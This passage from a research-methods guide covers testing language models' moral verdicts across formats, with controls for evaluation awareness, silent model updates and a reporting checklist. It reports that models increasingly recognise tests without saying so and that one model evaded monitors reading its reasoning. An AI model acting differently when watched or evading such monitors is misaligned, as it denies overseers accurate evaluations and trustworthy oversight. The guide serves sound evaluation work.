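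Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews the system card, or safety report, that OpenAI published with those models in November 2026. According to the card's highlights, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without mentioning it.

OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced tests of whether models behave as their developers intend. It also reports that o3 and newer models reasoned more about the test situation over the course of training to improve their capabilities. These findings come from safety tests, so they do not show how much recognizing a test changes a model's moral verdicts. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

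A researcher can measure how easily the model recognises each format as a test. In separate conversations, the researcher can show the model prompts from every format, mixed with real requests that users have agreed to share, and ask which ones look like tests. If the model picks out the letter choices far more often than the advice prompts, recognition is a possible cause of any difference between its verdicts in the two formats. The researcher can then rewrite the prompts until they look equally natural and repeat the comparison to see whether the difference remains. Searching the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested is less reliable, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

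Twin cases help only if the model is equally likely to take either one for a test. In the version of Dana's story with pressure, nobody outside the office has seen the logs, so that version may look more like a trap than the one in which the board can request them. A model that suspected a trap might enter the true figure, and the comparison would then understate the effect of pressure.

### When the model changes during the study

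Most leading models run on their developers' servers, and a developer can change the weights, the hidden instructions or the software without changing the model's name. A result from March may therefore not describe the model that answers under the same name in June. For this reason, Huang treats the model version, the settings of each request and the date of each answer as part of what the experiment measures.

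A change in the model during a study can also be mistaken for an effect of format. If a researcher collects all the ratings in March and all the advice in April, an update in between would look like a difference between rating and advising. Mixing the formats in random order throughout the study prevents this, because an update will then affect them about equally. Repeating a small set of identical prompts at the start, middle and end can reveal a change larger than the noise floor.

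Using a dated version of the model, where the developer offers one, reduces the risk that the model will change between tests. A model with public weights gives researchers more control because they can keep the same file. Even then, differences in how a server processes requests can still alter the replies.

### What to report

- The purpose of the test, and the format in which people will use the model.
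- The full prompts, including system prompts, and everything besides the task that differs between formats.
- The model version, temperature, reasoning setting and dates.
- The number of cases, the number of repeats and the noise floor in each format.
- The verdicts in each format, with neutral answers, refusals and unreadable replies counted separately.
- The change in probability between formats, as well as the flip rate.
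- Who or what read the free text, and how often the readers agreed.
- The results of the controls, including the one that should produce a gap.
- How often the model took each format for a test.
- Any average across formats, with its weights and the reason for using it.
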